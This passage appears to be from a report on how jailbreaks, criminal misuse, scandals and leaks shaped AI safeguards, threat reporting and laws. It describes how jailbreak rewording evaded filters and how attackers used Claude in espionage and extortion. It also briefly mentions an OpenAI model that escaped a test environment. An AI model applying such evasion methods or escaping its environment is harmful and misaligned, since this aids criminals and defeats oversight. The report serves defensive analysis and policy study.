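Either way, the training set also needs harmless examples. If every example of a certain style is an attack, the system learns to reject the style, including when a novelist or a teacher uses it for something innocent. Jiang and colleagues therefore included four kinds of request in their set of 262,000 examples:

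| | Plain wording | Wording that resembles a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | about 50,000 | about 83,000 |
| Harmless request | about 50,000 | about 79,000 |

They trained models on different parts of this set and found that all four kinds helped. The full set gave the best balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with little or no loss of general ability.

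The last step before release is to test the classifier for both missed attacks and false alarms. Even a low false-alarm rate can block more harmless requests than attacks, because attacks make up a tiny share of what people send. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, and 1,000 of them use a certain jailbreak. A classifier that catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else will stop 990 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. To make the two numbers equal, the developer has to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.01%. It can do this by requiring stronger evidence before the classifier blocks a request, but then more attacks get through. Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model reduces the problem, because a user whose request is wrongly flagged gets a worse answer instead of no answer.

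The test for missed attacks should include variants that the developer did not train on, and *Rapid Response* is the more informative of the two projects on this point. Peng and colleagues compared five defences, including automatically written text filters and extra instructions for the model. They gave each defence a few examples from each of six known jailbreak strategies, then tested it on new attacks of the same kind and on altered versions designed to differ from those examples. They also counted how often each defence refused ordinary requests from real conversations.

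A retrained classifier worked best. After the researchers trained it on one example of each strategy and the generated variants, attacks of the same kind succeeded less than 1/240th as often as before, and altered versions less than 1/15th as often. An attack that originally worked 30% of the time would then work about 0.1% of the time, or 2% if altered. The second figure is probably the better guide to real use, since attackers change their methods once they notice a fix. The number of variants and the quality of the model that wrote them both made a large difference.

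These results make a single published jailbreak much more useful to a developer, because it can help expose others too. But somebody still has to see that first example, so the method does nothing against a technique that stays secret.

### Whether developers do this, and how well it holds

The 2023 data contain an early sign that OpenAI was responding to public jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues tested public jailbreaks against six models, using questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's rules prohibited. But five of the jailbreaks still worked 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days, so anyone, including OpenAI, could have found it.

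After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the collected jailbreaks succeeded less than a tenth of the time. OpenAI had not announced any new safeguard. When Shen and colleagues changed 10% of the words in the most effective remaining jailbreaks, their success rate rose from 48% to 86%. Changing 1% of the words made little difference. This suggests that the safeguard recognised particular wordings, which would make sense if OpenAI had built it from jailbreaks already in circulation. The researchers could only observe the model from outside, so they could not confirm this.

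Separate filters were no better at the time. The three that the study tested, including OpenAI's own moderation tool, lowered the success rate by only two to nine percentage points, so developers lost little by relying on trained refusals instead.

When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could respond to a newly discovered jailbreak by generating similar synthetic ones and training a new classifier on them. To train its "constitutional classifiers", Anthropic starts with a written list of what to allow and what to block, and a language model writes examples of both. Anthropic then rewrites some of the examples in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks, so published attacks help teach the classifier to recognize harmful requests when they are disguised.

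This division helps with rewording, because the classifier learns about the subject of a request as well as its style. In June, the programmer Willison (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with the transferable attacks that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, and thought these classifiers looked relevant. He noted that Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Claude Mythos, the more restricted counterpart of Fable.

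Anthropic now also collects attacks more deliberately, through an open HackerOne channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers are unpaid, but they may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. Most developers have no comparable channel and exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in AI Frontiers.

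A company that has a procedure may not apply it to every report. In July 2026 a researcher working with colleagues from CERT, the centre founded after the Morris worm, described several ways around the protections in Anthropic's chatbots. By December the researcher complained that a jailbreak still worked and that Anthropic did not answer emails, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report. This is only the researcher's account, and Anthropic may have considered the jailbreak too minor to fix. But five months is a long time to leave a serious flaw open when the method needs only one example.

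### Do open collections help criminals?

Criminals can also read published jailbreaks, and a voting site spares them the testing by moving the effective ones to the top. Shen and colleagues noted that jailbreaks were already appearing in underground services that misused public models, and published their dataset after deciding that the benefit to defenders outweighed the risk.

More recently, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim had built a commercial tool for attacking computer systems on top of jailbroken Claude models. The case shows that a working jailbreak can have commercial value. It is unclear whether Trim drew on public jailbreak collections, and someone able to build such a product might not have needed to.

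Jailbreakers can defend publishing their attacks with the argument Hobbs and Dodd made about rogues and locks, and they have better evidence for it. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* describes a study in which 92 people of varying backgrounds tried to jailbreak language models, and those without technical training could do it. If a beginner can invent a jailbreak, a public collection saves a criminal some time but gives him little he could not have found himself.

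That argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The models in those early studies mostly had weak protection, whereas a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack from Fable 5 has to get past classifiers as well as refusals. Participants who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often. As jailbreaking gets harder, a published method that still works becomes more useful to people who could not have found it themselves.

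Pliny and John V give a more radical reply in Latent Space, calling guardrails "security theater" that makes models less capable without making anyone safer. They argue that models with published weights are not far behind the best hosted ones, so a determined criminal will soon have an unrestricted model of similar ability. They would instead work on securing the systems around a model and preventing harm in the physical world. Pliny also says he predicted how attackers would use Claude, 11 months before Anthropic reported such an attack.

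The point about open models is serious, but it supports a narrower conclusion. If open models are some months behind, safeguards on the best hosted models give defenders those months to find and repair flaws with the stronger model before attackers have it. Publishing a jailbreak of a hosted model shortens that time. And if guardrails did nothing for safety, publishing ways around them could not improve safety by improving the guardrails, so jailbreakers who want credit for strengthening safeguards need a different argument.

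Open data on jailbreaks is valuable to people outside the large companies. Before WildTeaming, few public datasets existed for training a model to resist jailbreaks, because companies kept their safety data closed even when they published the model. A university group or small developer has no stream of private reports, so it can train only on what others have published. Dolly, an open model that Databricks released for commercial use, had so little protection that it answered 86% of the prohibited questions in Shen and colleagues' test without any jailbreak.

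Most of this benefit remains if an attack is published only after the developer has fixed the flaw. A dataset released then is nearly as useful for research and much less useful to criminals, at least where the developer hosts the model. The case for immediate publication is strongest when a developer ignores private reports. Shen and colleagues warned five organisations about their findings, and only one had acknowledged the warning by the time they submitted their paper.

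## Criminals, spies and pranksters: misuse that led to safeguards and laws

Unlike hobbyists who post jailbreaks for an audience, most criminals and spies hide what they do. Developers still learn from them in two ways. A company may notice the misuse on its own service, ban the account and build a detector for similar behaviour. If the company misses it, the harm may become a public scandal that leads customers, regulators and legislators to demand a change.

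### From a banned account to a detector

Large developers employ investigators for the first kind of case. Automated monitoring flags an account, and an investigator reads its history and looks for connected accounts. After banning them, the company may train a classifier on the pattern of misuse and pass technical details to victims, police and other firms. It may also publish a threat report, which describes how it detected and stopped misuse of its models.

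Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data and threaten to release it. The criminal may have attacked at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies. The stolen data included patient information and social security numbers, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for this kind of activity, added a second detection method and shared technical details with partners. These measures may protect future targets, but they could not undo the theft of records from patients who had probably never used Claude.

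In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group posed as security testers and divided its work into tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the practical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

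During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations, but the group had apparently already passed its access to some networks to other teams, which could continue without those accounts. Anthropic had detected the group through its sustained activity rather than any single request, so it improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began prototyping an early-warning system for autonomous attacks.

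A year later, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that the Chinese group's method had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Free attack software now provides much of what the group had to build for itself.

Encouragingly, none of the misuse in the same report involved Claude Fable or Mythos, the models with the strictest safeguards, apart from a case of copying by a rival developer. However, the report covers nine months, and Fable was public for less than three of them. The report would also omit any misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

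### What 832 banned accounts reveal

Judging whether misuse is getting worse requires looking at many cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the person behind it seemed, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted.

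Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such factors, so the score is zero if any factor is zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Suppose an investigator rates someone 0.9 for threat, 0.8 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact, because no victim is known. Multiplying gives 0. Adding the three with equal weights (invented here for simplicity) gives 57 out of 100, which would draw attention to a person who has built working malware but not yet used it. The drawback of adding is that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

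Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. For detection alone to explain it, Anthropic would have to have become about two and a half times better at catching serious offenders, relative to minor ones, in six months. That seems a lot but is not impossible, since the company was improving its classifiers that year and the risk score draws on them. The researchers also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the figures describe the mix of cases in their sample, not the total amount of misuse.

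The study is more useful as a guide to what a detector should look for. Neither technical skill nor the number of attack techniques a person used predicted the other parts of the score well. The typical account used 16 techniques. The Chinese espionage group used 30 and scored the maximum of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Asking Claude for help inside a network the attacker had already entered was a better warning sign. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move from one machine to another scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

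Anthropic responded by extending its classifiers, and the probes that monitor a model's internal activity, to cover behaviour typical of the high scorers. It also began requiring honest specialists to apply through a verification programme if they want to keep using the models for riskier security work that could serve attack or defence.

Google has used records of misuse to improve its tests of AI models. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They grouped these into seven typical attack patterns, identified the stages that took attackers the most effort and picked 50 test challenges aimed at those stages. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11. That score is long out of date, but the paper's criticism of earlier tests is still relevant.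 Those tests concentrated on exploiting software flaws and paid little attention to scouting targets or staying hidden, where AI could also help attackers considerably.

### When one company sees only part of the crime

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024 and had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) found that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster, without gaining new offensive abilities. A month later, Anthropic described a largely autonomous campaign. The two companies were watching different users, so both may be right about their own cases.

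Many of OpenAI's cases involve fraud or covert propaganda, and the first clue may come from outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment fraud, romance scams and police impersonation. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, cut off the group's access earlier in 2026 and published the case on 31 July. A messaging company can see scammers approach victims, while an AI developer can see them draft the messages. Banning scammers from one service may not stop them, because attackers sometimes use several AI models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out.

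Careless operators help investigators. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence campaign whose operators had ChatGPT polish internal work reports that discussed how they avoided detection. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts linked to a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the centre had hired local researchers who apparently believed the work was genuine.

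Bans work less well when attackers use somebody else's account. Businesses connect their software to a model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes extortionists linked to the ShinyHunters crime group who stole such a key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. This traffic looks to the developer like a legitimate customer's, and blocking the key also cuts off that customer.

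### Microsoft takes Storm-2139 to court

Microsoft had the same problem in July 2024, when it noticed outsiders using keys stolen from its customers. A group it calls Storm-2139 had built tools to get around the safeguards on Microsoft's image generator and sold access to others. Microsoft sued in Virginia in December 2024 under laws on computer crime, copyright, trademarks and racketeering. Its *Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses the defendants of generating thousands of harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities.

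The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. After the case became public in January 2025, members began to blame one another, some of them in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. Others in the group's channels published the lawyers' personal details and photographs. That February, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* named four men in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft also revoked the group's access and strengthened its safeguards, as Dark Reading reported in *Microsoft Cracks Down on Malicious Copilot AI Use*.

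Microsoft kept the images, the prompts and the names of the women and men pictured out of its court filings, which could otherwise have exposed the images to more people. The company said it had told known victims about the images and the case.

Microsoft presented the quarrels as evidence that the lawsuit was a powerful deterrent. They suggest that it frightened this group, but the wider trade in stolen AI access continued. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing criminal groups whose only aim was to steal access to AI models and sell it through brokers.

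### Can outsiders check a threat report?

Readers of a threat report usually have to trust the company that wrote it. After Anthropic published its espionage report in November 2025, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise. These traces of an attack, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, let other organisations search their own systems for the same intruder. He also said the techniques were standard and defenders could already detect them. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

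Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but shared some of the concerns. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes her as saying that outsiders still did not know how often people had to intervene or how reliable the model's output was. Those details affect how far readers can rely on the 80 to 90% figure. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the framework around Claude, which people had done. Anthropic also acknowledges in its report that Claude sometimes invented results, including passwords that did not work.

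Klein said that Anthropic had given indicators to companies and research labs that have sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public. This protects large firms better than small ones, since a clinic or a religious charity, like the victims in the August extortion case, is unlikely to have such an agreement. But attackers can also learn from public indicators what to change. The Russian espionage group in the September 2026 report used AI to rebuild its malware automatically whenever security software recognised it, so a published list might not have stayed useful for long.

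Indicators also let others verify the story, even after attackers have moved on. Anthropic included sections of indicators in its September 2026 report, along with snippets of malicious code and prompts, as an article carried by WDBO noted. It also linked the Russian group's attacks on hotel Wi-Fi to a report that Microsoft had published in July. It is unclear whether the earlier criticism caused this change. OpenAI had already made one such comparison possible in October 2025. Its *Cyber Operation* (2025) connected banned accounts to groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had described independently, and reported that someone had registered an account with an email address also used for phishing.

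Some attackers may also want publicity. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could have used their own. She suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted Washington to notice. Nothing else supports her theory, but if she is right, the report helped them get that attention.

### Why a scandal can produce a law

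Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden shock that draws attention to a problem. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon describes how the problems people worry about, the proposals specialists have prepared, and the political mood develop largely separately. Now and then someone gets a chance to bring the three together and pass a law. A disaster or scandal can create that chance, but attention soon moves elsewhere.

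In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event more narrowly, as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals a risk of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time.

The cases in threat reports rarely fit this definition. The company learns of them first, closes the accounts and publishes weeks or months later, usually without naming a victim. The Chinese espionage campaign led to a hearing in the US House of Representatives in December 2025, but the extortion of at least 17 organisations drew far less political attention than fake pictures of one singer had the year before.

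An early chatbot scandal shows that publicity alone is not enough to make AI safer. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American and talked to people on Twitter. Pranksters soon got it to post racist and antisemitic messages. Tay also insulted real people, including the game developer Zoë Quinn, whom online mobs had already harassed for more than a year. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day and apologised, saying it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

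Microsoft's next chatbot, Zo, avoided politics and religion so strictly that it shut down harmless conversations that touched on them. No law followed. Microsoft had ended the harm before any legislator could act, few people used such chatbots, and hardly any proposals for a law already existed.

### Two fakes in January 2024

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden urged them not to vote. The caller ID showed the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with it. Steve Kramer, a political consultant working for a rival candidate, had commissioned the recording. He said he had acted on his own to warn people about AI.

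ElevenLabs, whose software had produced the voice, suspended the account responsible. It then blocked users from cloning the voices of leading candidates in American and British elections. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, so callers need consent before using them in automated calls.

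Kramer's calls probably brought that ruling forward by weeks or months. It came 18 days after them, but the FCC had already opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls the previous November, and a group of state attorneys general had urged it to take this position days before the primary. The FCC later fined Kramer $6 million under older rules against faking caller ID. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

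In the same week as the robocall, fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X (formerly Twitter). One post reached about 47 million views before X suspended the account. The news site 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members were using Microsoft's Designer image tool. Microsoft tightened Designer's filters within days, and X temporarily blocked searches for Swift's name. Senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of such images sue, before the end of January. The Senate passed it that July, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended.

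Elliston Berry, a Texas schoolgirl, was 14 when a classmate made fake nude pictures of her in October 2023. Her family didn't have Swift's lawyers, millions of angry fans or White House attention, and they struggled for months to get Snapchat to remove the pictures, until Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and Berry campaigned for it. President Donald Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

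The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Swift images helped create the political mood for the law, but Representative Joseph Morelle had already introduced a federal bill against intimate deepfakes in May 2023. Companies also had proposals, and Microsoft set out its own for American lawmakers in *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content*, a few months after the scandal involving its tool.

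### Grok and the images of real people

In August 2025 a reporter for The Verge found that an xAI video tool produced topless footage of Taylor Swift without being prompted for nudity. Heeding this well-intentioned warning might have protected others. That December, X made it easy to edit pictures with xAI's chatbot Grok, and users began telling it to undress women in photographs, often in public replies to those women.

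The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. It extrapolated these totals from a sample of 20,000 images. The writer Ashley St. Clair, one of the women depicted, sued xAI in January 2026, saying that users had altered photographs of her, including one taken when she was 14.

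The company first responded on 9 January by restricting image generation on X to paying subscribers. This made users easier to identify but did not remove the ability to make sexualised images. Five days later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters journalists then tested Grok and still obtained sexualised images in most attempts, even when they said the person did not consent.

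Governments moved faster than they had in 2024. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had already created an offence of making intimate images of adults without consent, but it was not yet in force. The scandal prompted the government to bring it into force on 6 February, more than seven months after the Act passed. The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act again in January.

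### Laws that fit the last scandal

When a publicised case of misuse suddenly creates a chance to pass a law, lawmakers favour proposals that are already prepared and that address the case in the news. The resulting law may be poorly suited to the next kind of misuse.

| Measure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling, 2024 | AI voices in automated calls made without consent | Fake recordings posted online |
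| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Publishing intimate images, and platforms that fail to remove them | Most fakes in swimwear, and the supply of tools that make them |
| British offence, in force 2026 | People who create or request fake intimate images of adults | Companies that supply the tool |

The Take It Down Act was already law when the Grok scandal began, but it did little for most of the victims. Lawmakers had pictured a person who makes an image in one place and posts it in another, whereas Grok's users could make an image and publish it to an audience on one site. Many of the images showed women in bikinis, which the Act's definition of an intimate image does not cover, and the duty to remove images would not take effect for more than four months. Even with that duty in force, each victim has to find and report the images, which is a heavy burden for someone who may be the target of hundreds.

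Britain's Online Safety Act had a similar gap. Ofcom could investigate X as a platform where users share material, but said it could not investigate the separate Grok app for creating illegal images, because of how the Act treats chatbots. The government promised to extend the law to more chatbots. It also went ahead with a ban on "nudification" tools, which it had announced in December 2025, before the Grok images became a scandal.

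The European Parliament and EU member governments both backed adding a ban on AI systems that generate such images to the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The ban would require developers to act before anyone is harmed, which is closer to what a safety classifier does. But it would cover only sexual images, so it would not have stopped the call to New Hampshire.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal deadline gives platforms little time to check complaints and that the Act doesn't protect adequately against false ones. Platforms that fear a penalty may delete whatever people report, including lawful journalism or satire.

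## Leakers: which disclosures changed practice

The public could see what Grok did to people's photographs, but not who at xAI had approved the feature or whether anyone had objected. That kind of information usually has to come from inside a company.

The word "leak" covers three acts. Someone can release an asset, such as a model's weights, a program's source code or a chatbot's hidden instructions. An employee can pass internal documents to a journalist, or report a danger to a legally designated authority. The last of these is whistleblowing in the legal sense. Released weights reveal little about how a company behaves, and nobody can take them back. A leaked document can reveal a decision that no outside test would uncover, and it mainly harms the company's reputation and the leaker's career. A report to an authority does not circulate dangerous material, but the public may never learn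 what was in it.

### The LLaMA weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. In early March somebody posted a download link on 4chan. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal later complained that Meta had apparently done little vetting and that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

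Hobbyists quickly used the leaked model. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, recorded that one of them had the smallest version running within about ten days, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. Another ran it on a phone. Stanford researchers then built Alpaca, a version that followed instructions, but withheld its weights while they discussed releasing them with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called this ironic because bad actors would use the leaked model anyway while conscientious researchers kept to Meta's terms.

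Safety research also gained something from the leak. In 2023, Zou and colleagues developed their transferable attacks partly on Vicuna, a chatbot built from LLaMA. But academics could get LLaMA by applying to Meta, so the leak probably mattered more to people without a university post.

Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse anything, and it could not add safeguards to the leaked copies. VentureBeat reported that experts saw the senators' letter as a threat to open-source AI. Meta still released Llama 2 in July 2023 for almost anyone to download, including a chat version that it had red-teamed and trained to refuse harmful requests. The leak may have made that decision easier by showing how much outsiders would build, but Meta's chief AI scientist had already called open models key to the company's commercial success.

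There is little evidence that the LLaMA leak caused serious harm, mainly because the model was weak by today's standards. A similar leak now could be far worse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, notes that Claude Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks for them.

### Hidden instructions

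A system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Developers treated these prompts as secrets, but users began extracting them almost as soon as chatbots had them, and kept doing so. In February 2023, a student got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to reveal its instructions, including its internal code name, Sydney.

In August 2024 Anthropic began publishing the prompts for Claude's website and phone apps. Anthropic now says that getting Claude to reveal its system prompt is not a cybersecurity risk and that it doesn't intend to prevent this. Giving up the secrecy had almost no downside, and unlike a stricter classifier, it blocks no honest users. It also means that safeguards can't rely on attackers not knowing the instructions, which was never safe to assume.

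In February 2025 users of xAI's chatbot Grok found an instruction in its prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. In May another unauthorised change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI then published Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and promised to keep them up to date.

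Publishing the prompts did not prevent the next failure. That July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts, but outsiders could at least see which line xAI then removed from the published prompt. When the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in early June 2026, xAI had not updated the published prompts since December 2025. Either xAI had not changed its prompts for about half a year, or it had stopped publishing the changes as promised.

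Extraction alone doesn't force a company to publish its system prompts. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and xAI publish theirs. Anthropic's version leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools and doesn't cover businesses that connect their own software to the model. Regulators may see more than the public, because developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI agree to include the system prompt in their reports.

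In late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a document of roughly 14,000 tokens (word fragments) that Anthropic had used in training to describe the character and values it wanted Claude to have. Anthropic confirmed that the document was real and said it already planned to release a full new constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026. It had also published an earlier constitution in 2023, so Weiss probably brought publication forward by a few weeks at most.

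### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

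Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that he and other executives had signed. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

This is one of the clearest cases of a leak changing a company's conduct. The agreement's secrecy clause made outsiders unlikely to discover its terms, and OpenAI backed down so soon after the story that little else could explain the change. The leak harmed nobody outside the company, and the fix required only a few letters.

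The gain for safety was indirect. People who knew about risks could now speak without losing their savings, though no model became harder to misuse. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. In July, Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements.

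Meta did not follow, and obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company. Each breach could cost her $50,000. The Future of Life Institute scored companies out of ten on whether they state that non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports. Meta scored zero, OpenAI seven and Anthropic nine.

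### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules, which legal, policy and engineering staff had approved, allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

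That April, The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the newspaper's tests manufactured, though it made some changes. It could not dismiss its own rulebook that way. The rulebook showed that the company had considered such conversations and chosen to permit some of them, which the tests could not show.

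Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the next day, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies within two weeks. At the end of August, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. In September, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they tested their companion chatbots. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026.

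The leak caused the first of these changes, because Meta removed the passages in response to a reporter's questions. It deserves less credit for the later ones, since bereaved parents were suing chatbot companies at the same time and California lawmakers were already working on a companion chatbot bill.

### The early exposure of Claude Mythos

Two of the best-known leaks of 2026 were accidents by Anthropic and involved no leaker. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that the company had made close to 3,000 files public by leaving internal material in a data store that anyone could search. The material included a draft blog post about Claude Mythos, in which the company warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2026) that the model existed and called it "a step change"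 in performance. Five days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that a second accident had exposed the source code of Claude Code.

Anthropic announced Mythos in April and limited access to selected organisations. The leak probably did not cause that restriction, because the company had already written its warning and was testing the model with a small group of early customers. The public learned of the danger some days sooner, but neither accident is known to have led to a safeguard on the model. Securing the data store did not prevent the second leak, which suggests the first fix was narrow.

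### What whistleblower law covers

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer broke the law. They do little for people who report a new danger that is still legal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether federal law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government.

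Lawmakers have tried three main remedies:

| | California's SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU reporting channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Proposed in May 2025, not passed | Open since November 2025 |
| Who can use it | Employees, with wider rights for those who handle the gravest risks | AI employees, and contractors in a 2026 version | Anyone with a professional link to a developer |
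| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the Act | Breaches of law and "substantial and specific" dangers | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Main gap | Contractors and smaller dangers | No protection until Congress acts | No EU protection from retaliation for most staff abroad |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or a serious crime or cyberattack by a model with no meaningful human oversight. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this excludes attacks directed by people, however large. An employee who warned of something like the 2025 Chinese espionage campaign, in which people chose the targets, might therefore have no protection.

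Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" critical safety incidents are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed eligibility. Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them for red-teaming, and outside researchers depend on separate safe-harbour promises. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a large developer, but an employee can also sue for damages.

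SB 53 is stronger on the burden of proof. An employee has to show only that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. This matters because motives are hard to establish from outside. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned feature for erotic conversations and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and not because of her objections. SB 53's rule might not help in a case like this, because such concerns probably fall outside its definition of a catastrophic risk.

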